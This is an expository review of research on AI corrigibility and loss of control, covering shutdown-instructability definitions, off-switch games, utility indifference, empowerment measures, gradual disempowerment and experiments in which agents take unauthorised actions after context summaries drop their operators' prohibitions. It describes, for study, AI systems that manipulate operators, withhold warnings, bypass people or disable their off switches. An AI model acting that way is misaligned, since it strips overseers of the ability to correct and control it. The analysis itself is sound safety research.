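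Each of the three failures can also be either an active or a passive loss of control. An AI can undermine vigilance by lying, or people can lose it through inattention. Caution can fail because an AI deliberately made itself indispensable, or because managers saved money on staff. Each failure needs a different remedy. A better off switch doesn't help people who don't know they should use it, and better reports don't help a hospital that can't manage without the system.

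Vigilance depends on the person as well as the system, so Carey and Everitt define shutdown instructability relative to a particular person and interaction. The same chatbot might be shutdown instructable with an attentive adult but not with a child. A person who always asks for shutdown is vigilant but gets little use from the system.

### Two chatbots with the same results

Carey and Everitt illustrate the definition with a chatbot trained to keep people talking. A given person values the conversation with probability one half. Continuing the conversation gives the person a utility of 1 if they value it and −1 if they don't. Shutting down gives them a utility of 0. People ask for what they want unless the chatbot manipulates them, in which case they ask for the opposite.

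One policy is to respect the person's choice and obey it. Another is to manipulate the person and then do the opposite of what they request. Carey and Everitt's functions give these results:

| Policy | Does the person value the conversation? | Request | Chatbot | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | Yes | Continue | Continues | 1 |
| Respect and obey | No | Shut down | Shuts down | 0 |
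| Manipulate and invert | Yes | Shut down | Continues | 1 |
| Manipulate and invert | No | Continue | Shuts down | 0 |

Each policy has an expected utility of $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = \tfrac12$. The two inversions cancel out, so the manipulated person always gets what they originally wanted. But only the respectful chatbot is shutdown instructable. If a tester sets the request to "shut down", the manipulative chatbot always continues, so its probability of obeying is 0 instead of 1.

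The manipulative chatbot fails only the obedience condition. Forced shutdown would give the person 0, which is never more than they already get, so a vigilant person would never have to ask for it. Shutdown also never takes them below 0, so the chatbot is cautious. The manipulation itself breaks none of the three conditions. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their definition allows this general kind of manipulation. An AI might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and still satisfy the definition as long as the overall result was good for them. Soares and colleagues' second criterion would rule this out.

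Carey and Everitt call a system *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever that would be better for the person, given what the person knows, whether or not anyone asks it to. Every shutdown-instructable system is shutdown aligned, but the reverse does not hold, since the manipulative chatbot is shutdown aligned without being shutdown instructable. Shutdown alignment is practical in that nobody has to supervise the system all the time, but people then depend on the system being right about what they want.

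### Why the three conditions protect people

A short proof shows that a shutdown-instructable system has non-negative expected utility. Let $A$ be the set of situations in which, given what the person knows, shutdown has the higher expected utility.

- Within $A$, a vigilant person asks for shutdown and an obedient system shuts down. The person therefore gets exactly what shutdown would give them.
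- Outside $A$, the system's policy is at least as good as shutdown, because otherwise the situation would be in $A$.

Averaging over all situations gives

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \;\geq\; 0.$$

Obedience and vigilance give the first inequality, and caution gives the second. The proof makes no assumption about the system's goals, so people would do no worse on average than the neutral level even if the system pursued something absurd.

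The guarantee covers only the average, and it depends on how much the person knows. Suppose an AI's plan has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −50, and the AI has information showing which it will be. If the AI withholds this information, the plan has an expected value of $9 - 5 = 4$, so a vigilant person may let it proceed. If the AI shared it, the person would stop the bad plan, and the expected value would rise to 9. A system can therefore meet the condition while withholding information people need, provided that the plan's expected value is positive given what they know.

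### When people change their minds

The two chatbots differ once the person's values change. Suppose the person no longer cares about the conversation and only wants to be obeyed, with a utility of 1 for obedience and −1 for disobedience. The respectful chatbot now scores 1. The manipulative one always disobeys and scores −1, which is worse than forced shutdown. Forced shutdown would match the request half the time, for an average of 0.

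In 2020 Alexander Turner proposed that people want corrigible systems because they want a property he called *non-obstruction*. A system is non-obstructive over a set of possible changes in a person's values and behaviour if, after each change, the person does at least as well with the system as with shutdown. Michael Dennis suggested in reply that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve non-obstruction. Carey and Everitt prove a version of this claim. They show that a policy is non-obstructive across every change that leaves the person's vigilance intact if and only if it is obedient and keeps the person vigilant.

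Because of the last clause, the theorem covers someone who comes to dislike the chatbot and starts asking it to stop, but not someone who comes to dislike it and has also stopped paying attention, since the chatbot's obedience doesn't help someone who never asks it to stop. The theorem therefore leaves out much of passive loss of control, in which people's attention and skills are what change.

The theorem does not include caution, so a non-obstructive system could still make itself indispensable. People would then be no worse off with the system running than if they stopped it, but only because stopping it would leave them so badly off.

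### Making a system indifferent to its off switch

Carey and Everitt also used their definition to compare earlier proposals for keeping AI systems under control. The oldest is utility indifference. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person ready to set off explosives and destroy an AI at the first sign that it has turned against humanity. The AI could respond by taking control of the explosives or of the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it would have no reason to do either.

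A fixed reward for shutting down does not achieve this. Suppose an agent expects 10 points from finishing its job. If shutdown earns it 2 points, it will accept some cost to keep people away from the button. If shutdown earns it 50, it may do something alarming so that they press it. Soares and colleagues prove that both problems occur in general, and then consider a reward that adjusts itself. If $U_N$ is the agent's normal goal, $U_S$ a goal that rewards shutdown and $a_1$ its first action, the agent receives on shutdown an extra

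$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed};\, a_1].$$

With this addition, the agent expects the same value whether or not anyone presses the button. It shuts down on request, and it won't give up any progress toward its normal goal to change the chance of a press. But until the button is pressed, it acts as if a press could never happen, which leads to two further problems.

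First, the agent has no reason to prepare for shutdown. If it is writing software to control heavy machinery, it won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines obey the button. Second, it can gain by arranging for the button to be pressed after bad news. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the coin has landed heads in every case where the button stays unpressed, so it expects 10 and therefore builds the arm.

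A later version, causal indifference, solves the first problem. The agent plans for two cases, one where somebody sets the request to "continue" and one where they set it to "shut down", and ignores its influence over which happens. Because it has to do well in both, it has a reason to keep its machines stoppable.

Carey and Everitt show that both methods also assume that a system indifferent to whether it is asked to shut down will leave people vigilant. In their counterexample, manipulating the operator helps the AI slightly with its ordinary task and, as a side effect, sometimes keeps the operator from requesting shutdown. A system built with either method will manipulate the operator because it has no reason to avoid this side effect. Similarly, an agent might save time by writing shorter reports that leave out warnings its operator needs.

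Another proposal is to make an AI want to be shut down. Soares and colleagues worried that such a system would manipulate or threaten people into shutting it down. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) argues that this problem is not so serious, and describes the design as a tripwire, since an AI that learned how to escape human control would shut itself down instead of harming anyone. A system that did serious damage to provoke a shutdown would fail Carey and Everitt's caution condition, even if it then stopped promptly.

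### Systems that learn what people want

A different approach is to have the AI serve the person's goals while remaining uncertain about what they are. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a robot and a human. The robot doesn't know $U_a$, the value to the human of an action it could take. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

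Suppose the action is worth 4 to the human with probability 0.75 and −4 with probability 0.25. Acting at once has an expected value of $3 - 1 = 2$. Waiting has an expected value of 3, because a rational human permits the good action and blocks the bad one. The robot therefore gains 1 by leaving its off switch alone, and if the human switches it off, it has evidence that the action would have been a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with this aim never loses by waiting for a rational human, and strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

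The incentive disappears if the robot is sure of the answer and doubts the human's judgement. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer its passenger an off switch. The example is reasonable, but a system that mistakes an adult for a toddler will also ignore the switch.

The game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an AI has code that would delete some files for a person. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

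| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks first, the person does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, for an average of $(-1+5)/4 = 1$. If the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to $(3-1+5)/4 = 7/4$. The gain comes entirely from the case where the person would have refused code that works. So even an AI that shares a rational person's goals can do better for that person by bypassing them. This AI fails Carey and Everitt's standard for obedience, since setting the person's answer to "no" would not stop the legacy code. Garber and colleagues also find that giving the human more information can make the AI defer less often, so better-informed oversight does not necessarily mean more control.

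*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers what happens if programmers make a mistake. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In the example, a risky action is worth 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. In 10 per cent of cases, a sign error makes the system score the −50 outcome as 54. A system with this error always prefers the risky action, whatever it is instructed to do. The error and the bad outcome coincide 5 per cent of the time, which contributes $0.05 \times (-50) = -2.5$ to the average. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the average would be $1.9 - 2.5 = -0.6$. Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty system would still choose the risky action.

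If programmers instead hard-code the system to stop on command, the human can order the safe action and then a shutdown. A working system earns 1 and a faulty one is stopped at 0, for an average of 0.9. This stops working once the system can avoid situations in which the button is available. Carey argues more broadly that people need a shutdown button most when everything else has gone wrong, so it should rely on one small, verified component rather than on the system's whole model of human values. This is a serious objection to treating the off-switch game as a solution, because the theorem, though correct, applies only to systems whose model of human values is already good enough for deference to be useful.

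Carey and Everitt propose letting an AI pursue any reward, provided it satisfies obedience, vigilance and caution. If any policy satisfies all three, the method finds one. This follows immediately from the definition, so the hard part is checking the conditions.

### Can anyone apply the definition?

Caution and vigilance are both defined in terms of the person's true utility, which nobody can observe. Carey and Everitt recognise that this could make their method pointless. If programmers could write down a person's utility function, they could have the AI maximise it directly and would have much less need for instructions. Corrigibility was meant to protect people from mistakes in that function.

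They reply that existing methods aim to approximate vigilance and caution without full knowledge of human values. For vigilance, AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan in front of the person, developers could train agents to explain the consequences of their plans, and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, could help detect lies. For caution, developers could reward agents for actions with small or reversible effects. The definition then gives these methods a target. This is a fair defence of it as a guide to research, but it doesn't give an incident investigator a way to decide whether vigilance failed in a particular case. Obedience is the only one of the three conditions that testers can check without first settling what the person values.

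Another objection is that no real system does anything with probability 1. Carey and Everitt defend the strict standard with their theorem on non-obstruction: if a system disobeys even occasionally, there are possible people whom it would leave worse off than shutdown would. But the proof works by choosing a person for whom disobedience is as costly as necessary. If there is a limit to the harm, the argument for the three conditions survives small failures. Suppose the system runs on when it should have stopped with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and this never costs more than $M$. The same reasoning then gives

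$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] \geq -\varepsilon M.$$

With a failure rate of one in a thousand and a maximum loss of 500, the expected utility is at least −0.5. A company could reasonably accept that for a customer-service agent. For human extinction, $M$ is so large that the bound is not reassuring unless $\varepsilon$ is almost zero. Carey and Everitt leave it to later work to establish how closely a system must meet the strict conditions.

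Shutdown is also hard to define. Stopping a program on one computer is simple, but Soares and colleagues ask what an AI should do if it is told to shut down while constructing a building. If it immediately gives up control of its heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby. If it first dismantles what it has built, parts of the AI must keep running for hours or days. Carey and Everitt add the examples of a system that runs an electricity network and one that has outsourced its work to other agents. They suggest that a system would ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly hand control back to its user.

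Those two aims can conflict, since an orderly handover takes time and influence. The problem already arises with ordinary agents. If an agent has rented a server, scheduled a job for midnight and asked a second agent to finish a task, closing its window stops very little. In the model, $S=0$ requires that the subagents stop too, but even the definition of obedience is not fully operational until someone decides whether a scheduled job counts as a subagent.

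### Work from 2025 and 2026

Carey and Everitt observed in 2023 that no existing method met all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a reason for this. It shows that, for agents that maximise the total of a single reward over time, no reward can satisfy all five criteria across a whole class of problems where the agent can shut itself down or tamper with its own rewards. A particular reward might still work in a particular problem, and the result does not cover designs that add separate constraints, such as Carey and Everitt's.

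*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a procedure that turns a given goal into one under which the AI accepts updates. Its main advantage over the off-switch game is that it applies to any goal. The off-switch game assumes an AI that is already trying to do what the human wants, and building such an AI is an open problem.

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about an agent that can press its shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Under six assumptions, if the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably prevent the press, and if it has the opposite preference, it will press the button. The most contested assumption is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it interfered with the button.

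Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the theorem doesn't account for how a request to shut down can change what an AI prefers. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to dropping it, but prefer to drop it once its owner has asked. Similarly, an urgent request to stop gives an AI evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an AI that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent to defying them. Thorstad concludes that the theorem supports fears of catastrophe only if we also assume that the AI is badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. Carey's sign error shows how a system could be confused in this way, though not how likely that is.

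Thorstad also proposes a narrower version of the shutdown problem, in which the AI must stop on request, and not try to prevent requests, when its actions would lead to existential catastrophe. An agent that ignores a request to stop sorting files does not violate this standard, though Carey and Everitt would count it as disobedient. The narrow version suits arguments about existential risk, but it does not cover most of what an operator wants from an off switch.

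Thornley's own solution is to build agents that have preferences only between outcomes of the same length, so that they gain nothing by staying on for longer. Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents of this kind to collect coins on a grid, where a button delays shutdown. They scored each agent on usefulness, which compares its coins with the most it could have collected in the time it had, and on neutrality:

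$$\text{Neutrality}(\pi) = -\sum_{l} \Pr(L=l \mid \pi)\,\log_2 \Pr(L=l \mid \pi),$$

where $L$ is the length of the game. With two possible lengths, neutrality reaches its maximum of 1 when the agent picks each of them half the time. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both scores.

Thorstad objects that this neutrality can make an agent give up reward. In a game that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, an ordinary agent will press it whenever that leads to more coins, while a neutral one presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. *Corrigibility Transformation* adds that the method falls short of corrigibility, because such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. In Carey and Everitt's terms, the method is aimed at obedience. Neither score measures whether the person knows enough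 to ask for shutdown, or could accept the consequences of it.

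## Control as people's ability to set and reach goals

People usually want control over a machine, such as an off switch, as a means to something else. Chin and colleagues therefore define control by what people can achieve, whether or not they can direct any AI system. They point out that a farmer with a great harvest will stay hungry if he or she cannot cook. By their definition, people are in control if they can choose goals that are "plausibly attainable" but "not a foregone conclusion", and can then reliably reach them. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, wanted by a person, a company, a government or a looser group such as a research community.

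The qualifications exclude goals that are unattainable, such as faster-than-light travel, and goals that people can't reach reliably, such as winning the lottery by buying a ticket. The clause about foregone conclusions excludes goals that come about whatever anyone does. For example, someone who wants the sun to rise tomorrow will get what they want without controlling the sunrise.

### Four requirements

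Chin and colleagues name four things that control requires. The first is the ability to set goals and replace those that no longer make sense. Suppose a city buys an automated traffic system that moves cars as fast as possible. The city later decides to favour buses but finds that changing the system would cost too much. It can still reach its old goal but has lost the ability to adopt a new one.

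The second is a working control loop, in which people repeatedly sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. In 2023, a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States gave some users harmful advice. For someone trying to recover, this is a failure of sensing, because they act on wrong information.

The third is requisite variety, which means having enough capacity to handle whatever the environment produces. The payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven minutes for staff. The company cut back on hiring, and service got worse, especially in unusual cases. Its chief executive conceded that the cuts had gone too far.

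The fourth is sufficient alignment between the goals of the parts and those of the whole. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that contradicted the airline's policy. Chin and colleagues suggest it did so presumably because it was optimising to appear helpful.

People lost control in these cases, but no AI gained it. Several parties can lose control at once. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88 per cent of the language-model access that businesses bought in 2025, so one faulty model could disrupt thousands of customers without benefiting anyone.

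The four requirements overlap. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold. This was a lack of variety, because the seal could not work at that temperature, and also a misalignment, because NASA's goal of launching on schedule conflicted with its goal of launching safely. Investigators can use the list to look for causes, but not to sort incidents into separate classes.

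### Requisite variety and controllability

The law of requisite variety comes from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who published it in 1956. Suppose that without heating a room would be 0, 5, 10 or 15 degrees too cold, depending on the weather, and that the heater can add either 0 or 10 degrees. The best it can do is this:

| Too cold without heating | Heater adds | Too cold with heating |
|---|---|---|
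| 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5° | 0° | 5° |
| 10° | 10° | 0° |
| 15° | 10° | 5° |

Two different results remain, and no choice of two settings can reduce them to one. Each setting brings the room to exactly the right temperature in only one kind of weather, so four kinds of weather need four settings. More generally, if the same response never turns two different disturbances into the same result, then

$$\text{number of results} \;\geq\; \frac{\text{number of disturbances}}{\text{number of responses}}.$$

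Capacity also includes speed, since a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year will fail however powerful the heater is. Capacity also has to be available in practice. If the owner caps a strong heater at half power to save fuel, Chin and colleagues would say the heater has the intrinsic variety it needs but not the effective variety.

The law implies that AI can reduce people's control in two ways. It can remove responses, as when a company dismisses the staff who handled difficult cases, or it can add disturbances. For example, courts may face fake evidence that takes far less work to generate than to check.

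Engineers have a related but different concept. They call a system controllable if, from any starting state, some sequence of inputs will bring it to any chosen state in a finite time. For a linear system with $n$ state variables,

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the state and $u_t$ the input, this holds exactly when the matrix $[B,\, AB,\, \dots,\, A^{n-1}B]$ has rank $n$. Imagine two rooms with a heating and cooling unit in the first. Each hour, each room's temperature moves a tenth of the way towards the other's. Then

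$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad [B,\,AB]=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rank is 2, so the unit can bring both rooms to any pair of temperatures. If the wall between them let no heat through, the rank would be 1, and the unit could not affect the second room.

A controllable system can still leave people without control in Chin and colleagues' sense. The unit can bring the rooms to 18 and 22 degrees at the same moment, but it cannot keep them there because heat flows between them. The controllability test also assumes that the unit has unlimited power, so a real one may lack requisite variety. The system can be controllable even if nobody can decide what temperature they want. Chin and colleagues consider engineering definitions too narrow, because a teacher or a political party can be in control without any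 comparable physical mechanism.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system disobeys and AI systems make no coordinated bid for power.

Their argument starts with two reasons why these institutions serve people. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second, which Kulveit and colleagues consider more important, is that the institutions depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. Most people have money to spend because companies need their work, and companies make what people want because people have that money. Governments similarly rely on citizens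 for taxes, labour and soldiers.

If AI does the work more cheaply, both mechanisms weaken. A strike loses its force once the employer can manage without the strikers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not. People could try to protect their position through law, but the companies that profit from replacing them could use their growing wealth to influence legislation and public opinion.

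Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, through investments or a basic income, while AI systems make a growing share of the decisions.

The second outcome is harder to recognise as a loss. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in an AI-run economy to cattle on an industrial farm, which have food and shelter but neither understand nor influence the systems that provide them. Under the clause about foregone conclusions, people have no control over their food if it arrives whatever they do. Neither statistics on living standards nor a test of whether each AI system shuts down on request would reveal this loss.

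The likelihood of these scenarios is uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. A society with failing institutions might be unable to sustain that progress. Oil revenue provides a rough precedent for governments that do not need their citizens' taxes, with mixed results. Several Gulf monarchies tax their citizens lightly and give them little say, but Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. Kulveit and colleagues themselves call for ways to estimate how far disempowerment has gone.

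### Influence in bits

One candidate for such a measure is older than the debate about AI risk. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed to measure an agent's control as the capacity of the channel from its actions to its surroundings. The agent can be an animal, a robot or a person. In a state $s$, its empowerment is

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} \sum_{a,\,s'} p(a)\,p(s' \mid s,a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid s,a)}{p(s' \mid s)}.$$

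Here $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to the result $s'$, and $p(s' \mid s)$ is the overall probability of that result. The maximum is over all probability distributions the person could use to choose an action. Empowerment is the most an observer could learn about the person's action by seeing only the result.

Suppose a manager can approve any of four budgets, and each leads to different spending. If the manager picks each with probability ¼, every logarithm is $\log_2(1/\tfrac14) = 2$, so the manager has 2 bits of empowerment. If an AI system that carries out the budgets turns all four into the same spending, each fraction becomes 1 and its logarithm 0, so the manager has 0 bits. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes this case, in which every action leads to the same next state, as having no control over the environment. If the AI instead merged the budgets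 into two pairs, with different spending for each pair, the manager would have 1 bit. If it chose the spending at random, the manager would again have 0 bits, because the variation in spending would not depend on the manager's choice.

*Empowerment* (2013), a later introduction to the idea, stresses that the measure concerns potential influence. A manager who approves the same budget every year still has 2 bits of empowerment. Empowerment therefore fits a definition of control as an ability, but it does not reflect passive loss of control until disuse has removed options.

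Its main weakness is that it does not depend on what anyone wants. The four budgets might be equally useless to the manager. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that the measure has no clear interpretation as an ability to reach goals.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, had already proposed an alternative. For each goal $g$ that a person might have, they estimate the probability $V(g)$ that the person would reach it, given what they know, how well they make decisions and what others are likely to do. The person's power is then

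$$W = \log_2 \sum_g V(g)^{\zeta},$$

where a value of $\zeta$ above 1 gives extra weight to goals the person can reach reliably. Heitzig and Potham favour $\zeta = 2$. Alexander Turner's measure of power also averages over possible goals, but he applies it to the AI agent.

The table compares the two measures when $\zeta = 2$ and each possible result counts as one goal.

| Situation | Empowerment | Power ($W$) |
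|---|---|---|
| Four actions with four certain, distinct results | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Two actions with two certain, distinct results | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Two actions, each a coin toss between two results of its own | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Four possible results, one of them certain whatever the person does | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Four equally likely results, whatever the person does | 0 bits | −2 bits |
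| Fifty actions with fifty distinct results, for a person who often chooses badly | 5.6 bits | −0.2 bits |

In the coin-toss case, the person can reach any of four results with probability ½, so the sum is $4 \times (\tfrac12)^2 = 1$ and its logarithm is 0. Empowerment does not account for this unreliability, because the result still shows which coin the person tossed.

The last row uses a standard model of imperfect choice, in which a person facing $k$ options picks the one they want with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+k-1)$. With $\beta = 2$ and fifty options, the probability is only 13 per cent. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, this person has the most power with about six options ($e^2 - 1$). An AI that offered as many choices as possible would maximise empowerment but make it harder for people to get what they want.

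Heitzig and Potham also add up power across people, using a formula that gives much more weight to those who have least. With their preferred setting, total power is $-\sum_h 2^{-W_h}$, where $W_h$ is person $h$'s power in bits. Two people with 1 bit each give $-(\tfrac12+\tfrac12) = -1$. If one of them falls to 0 bits, the total is below −1 however much power the other gains. Taking away someone's last choice between two options therefore lowers the total, even if it gives more power to another person who already has at least 1 bit.

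They want AI systems to pursue this quantity as their objective. In a small simulated grid, they trained a robot to increase the power of a person behind a locked door, without telling it where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour in a tiny world with one person. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the standard definition of empowerment does not extend directly to several interacting agents. Estimating gradual disempowerment would require computing such a measure for something like a national economy, which nobody has yet done with either measure.

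Heitzig and Potham expect that a robot with this objective would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroys it, since people would permanently lose its help. If it estimated that it was useful enough, it might disable the pause button too. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. A robot that disables its own off switch fails Carey and Everitt's obedience condition, so an AI could increase people's power to reach their goals while reducing their control over the AI itself.

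### Is the concept too wide?

Chin and colleagues accept that, on their definition, loss of control is old and common. It happens when people miss trains, companies damage goods and governments lose elections. Chin and colleagues also leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to context and to whoever sets the goals. An engineer can require equipment to work 95 per cent of the time, but no comparable figure exists for a government that wants policies voters like. Two observers could therefore apply the definition correctly and still disagree about whether the same government has control.

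A more serious problem is that people can adjust their goals to what they can get. Chin and colleagues consider people in control if they set only plausible goals and have adequate means of reaching them. If AI systems ran a country and its citizens gave up on politics, wanting only what they could still get, those citizens might count as in control. Chin and colleagues can reply that these citizens have lost the ability to set goals in one area, which counts as a partial loss of control under their definition. But detecting that loss requires knowing which goals people could reach if they had them. Heitzig and Potham's measure covers such goals because it sums over possible goals, regardless of which ones people currently hold.

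To keep so wide a concept useful for identifying risks from AI, Chin and colleagues say that any claim about loss of control has to specify who loses it and at what level. They argue that what matters most is whether people can recover. The Titanic could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but five sank it. Klarna lost control of its service quality and began hiring again to correct the problem. The disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe might leave nobody able to make such a correction. Chin and colleagues offer their account as a complement to work on AI systems that defeat human oversight, and they acknowledge that stronger institutions might not be enough against such a system.

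This answer makes the concept usable, mostly because of the details it adds. Recoverability is close to what Stix and colleagues call persistence. The definition doesn't specify what causes the loss, so calling a loss an AI risk requires comparing it with what would have happened without AI. Klarna might have had the same trouble if it had moved its customer service to an understaffed call centre.

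Some writers object that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it. Chin and colleagues agree that humanity has no central authority or explicit objectives, but they cite the response to ozone depletion as a case where humanity acted as if it had both. Scientists detected the damage, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the ozone layer began to recover.

Chin and colleagues' definition also avoids Nyholm's objection to controlling others, the worst form of which is slavery, because it focuses on people's own goals and does not require them to control AI systems. But the definition is neutral about what people use their control for, so a government that used AI to silence its opponents would gain control while they lost it.

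## Loss of control as an unauthorised effect

In *The Missing Boundary* (September 2026), Ying and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab proposed a definition of loss of control that compares what an agent did with what its operator allowed. An observer can apply it without knowing what people want, which Chin and colleagues' definition requires, or what is good for them, which Carey and Everitt's requires.

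### Action, permission and effect

At each step $t$ of a run, the environment is in some state $s_t$, such as the contents of a mailbox, and the agent takes an action $a_t$. The authorised set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{auth}}(s_t)$ contains the actions the operator permits in that state. $\Delta(s_t,a_t)$ is the change the action makes in the part of the world that an outsider can observe, and $\varnothing$ means no change. A run counts as loss of control if, at any step,

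$$a_t \notin \mathcal{A}_{\text{auth}}(s_t) \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta(s_t,a_t) \neq \varnothing,$$

and no safeguard interrupts the change.

Suppose an operator asks an agent to list emails worth deleting and then wait for approval. If the agent deletes three messages without waiting, the operator has lost control. If it only considers deleting them, or the mail system blocks the attempt, the definition does not apply. The operator's approval of the list changes the state, so the same deletion is then authorised.

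*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula but calls such actions "overeager" and treats them as a problem of authorisation. Its version also covers an agent that reads a sensitive file, such as a password store, without changing anything. Ying and colleagues' formula, taken literally, does not count this as an effect.

### The experiment

Ying and colleagues tested five models in a simulated workplace. The tasks came from 16 domains, including email, cloud computing, customer refunds and content moderation. Every task was legitimate, and the agent could always finish properly, by completing the work within its permissions, reporting that it was blocked or asking the operator. A program then labelled each run. The researchers varied three factors independently:

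- **Goal pressure** adds urgency, such as a release deadline, but gives the agent no further permissions.
- **Missing constraints** means that, partway through, a progress summary replaces the agent's record of the conversation and leaves out the operator's prohibitions. Real agents also summarise their records when these grow too long for the model, a process called compaction.
- **Unsafe opportunity** means that a tool for the forbidden action becomes available.

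There are eight combinations of these factors. With six domains, five models and five repetitions, that made 1,200 runs. The table combines the runs with and without goal pressure.

| Operator's prohibitions | Forbidden action | Runs with loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| In view | Unavailable | 0 of 300 |
| In view | Available | 28 of 300 (9.3%) |
| Missing | Unavailable | 0 of 300 |
| Missing | Available | 165 of 300 (55%) |

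Both zeros follow from the definition, because an agent can't cause an unauthorised effect if it has no unauthorised action to take. The informative comparison is between 9.3 and 55 per cent. Goal pressure had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49 to 61 per cent when the prohibitions were missing and the forbidden action was available, though the rate fell slightly for one of the five models.

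The researchers then ran 250 trials in the ten remaining domains, with all three factors present. Agents caused an unauthorised effect in 62 per cent of these trials. The rate ranged from 30 to 92 per cent across models, and across domains from 20 per cent for granting access rights to 100 per cent for rolling back live software. When the researchers repeated the 250 trials with the prohibitions visible to the agents, the rate fell to 0. With 95 per cent confidence, the true rate for tasks like these ten is therefore no higher than roughly 1.2 per cent when the prohibitions are visible. Visible rules were not always enough, however, since agents in the first six domains broke them 28 times.

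A last comparison tested whether summaries are harmful in themselves. In four domains, agents given a summary that included the prohibitions caused no unauthorised effects in 100 runs. When the summary omitted the prohibitions, the rate was 87 per cent. That figure comes from runs in the previous study, in the four domains where the rate had been highest, so 62 per cent is the better guide to all ten domains. The comparison is still fair because both kinds of summary were tested on the same tasks.

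### Uninformed or out of control?

An agent that can no longer see a rule may be uninformed rather than out of control. One operator in the experiment told an agent to prepare, but not carry out, a plan for reversing a faulty software update, and to wait for the release owner if a preliminary check failed. The summary gave the objective as recovering the live service and mentioned that a direct rollback was available. It omitted the instruction not to carry out the plan and widened the task, so many human employees would have acted on it too.

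*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides evidence for this objection. Chen tested seven models as agents and had real models write the summaries instead of removing the rules by hand. The agents never broke a rule while it was in full view, but they broke it in 30 per cent of runs after compaction. When they had never been given the rule, they did the forbidden thing in 47 per cent of runs. Chen also exchanged the summaries between models. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7 per cent of runs when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53 per cent when it worked from DeepSeek's. Each of these two figures comes from only 15 runs, but the difference is large and suggests that the fault lay mainly in the summaries.

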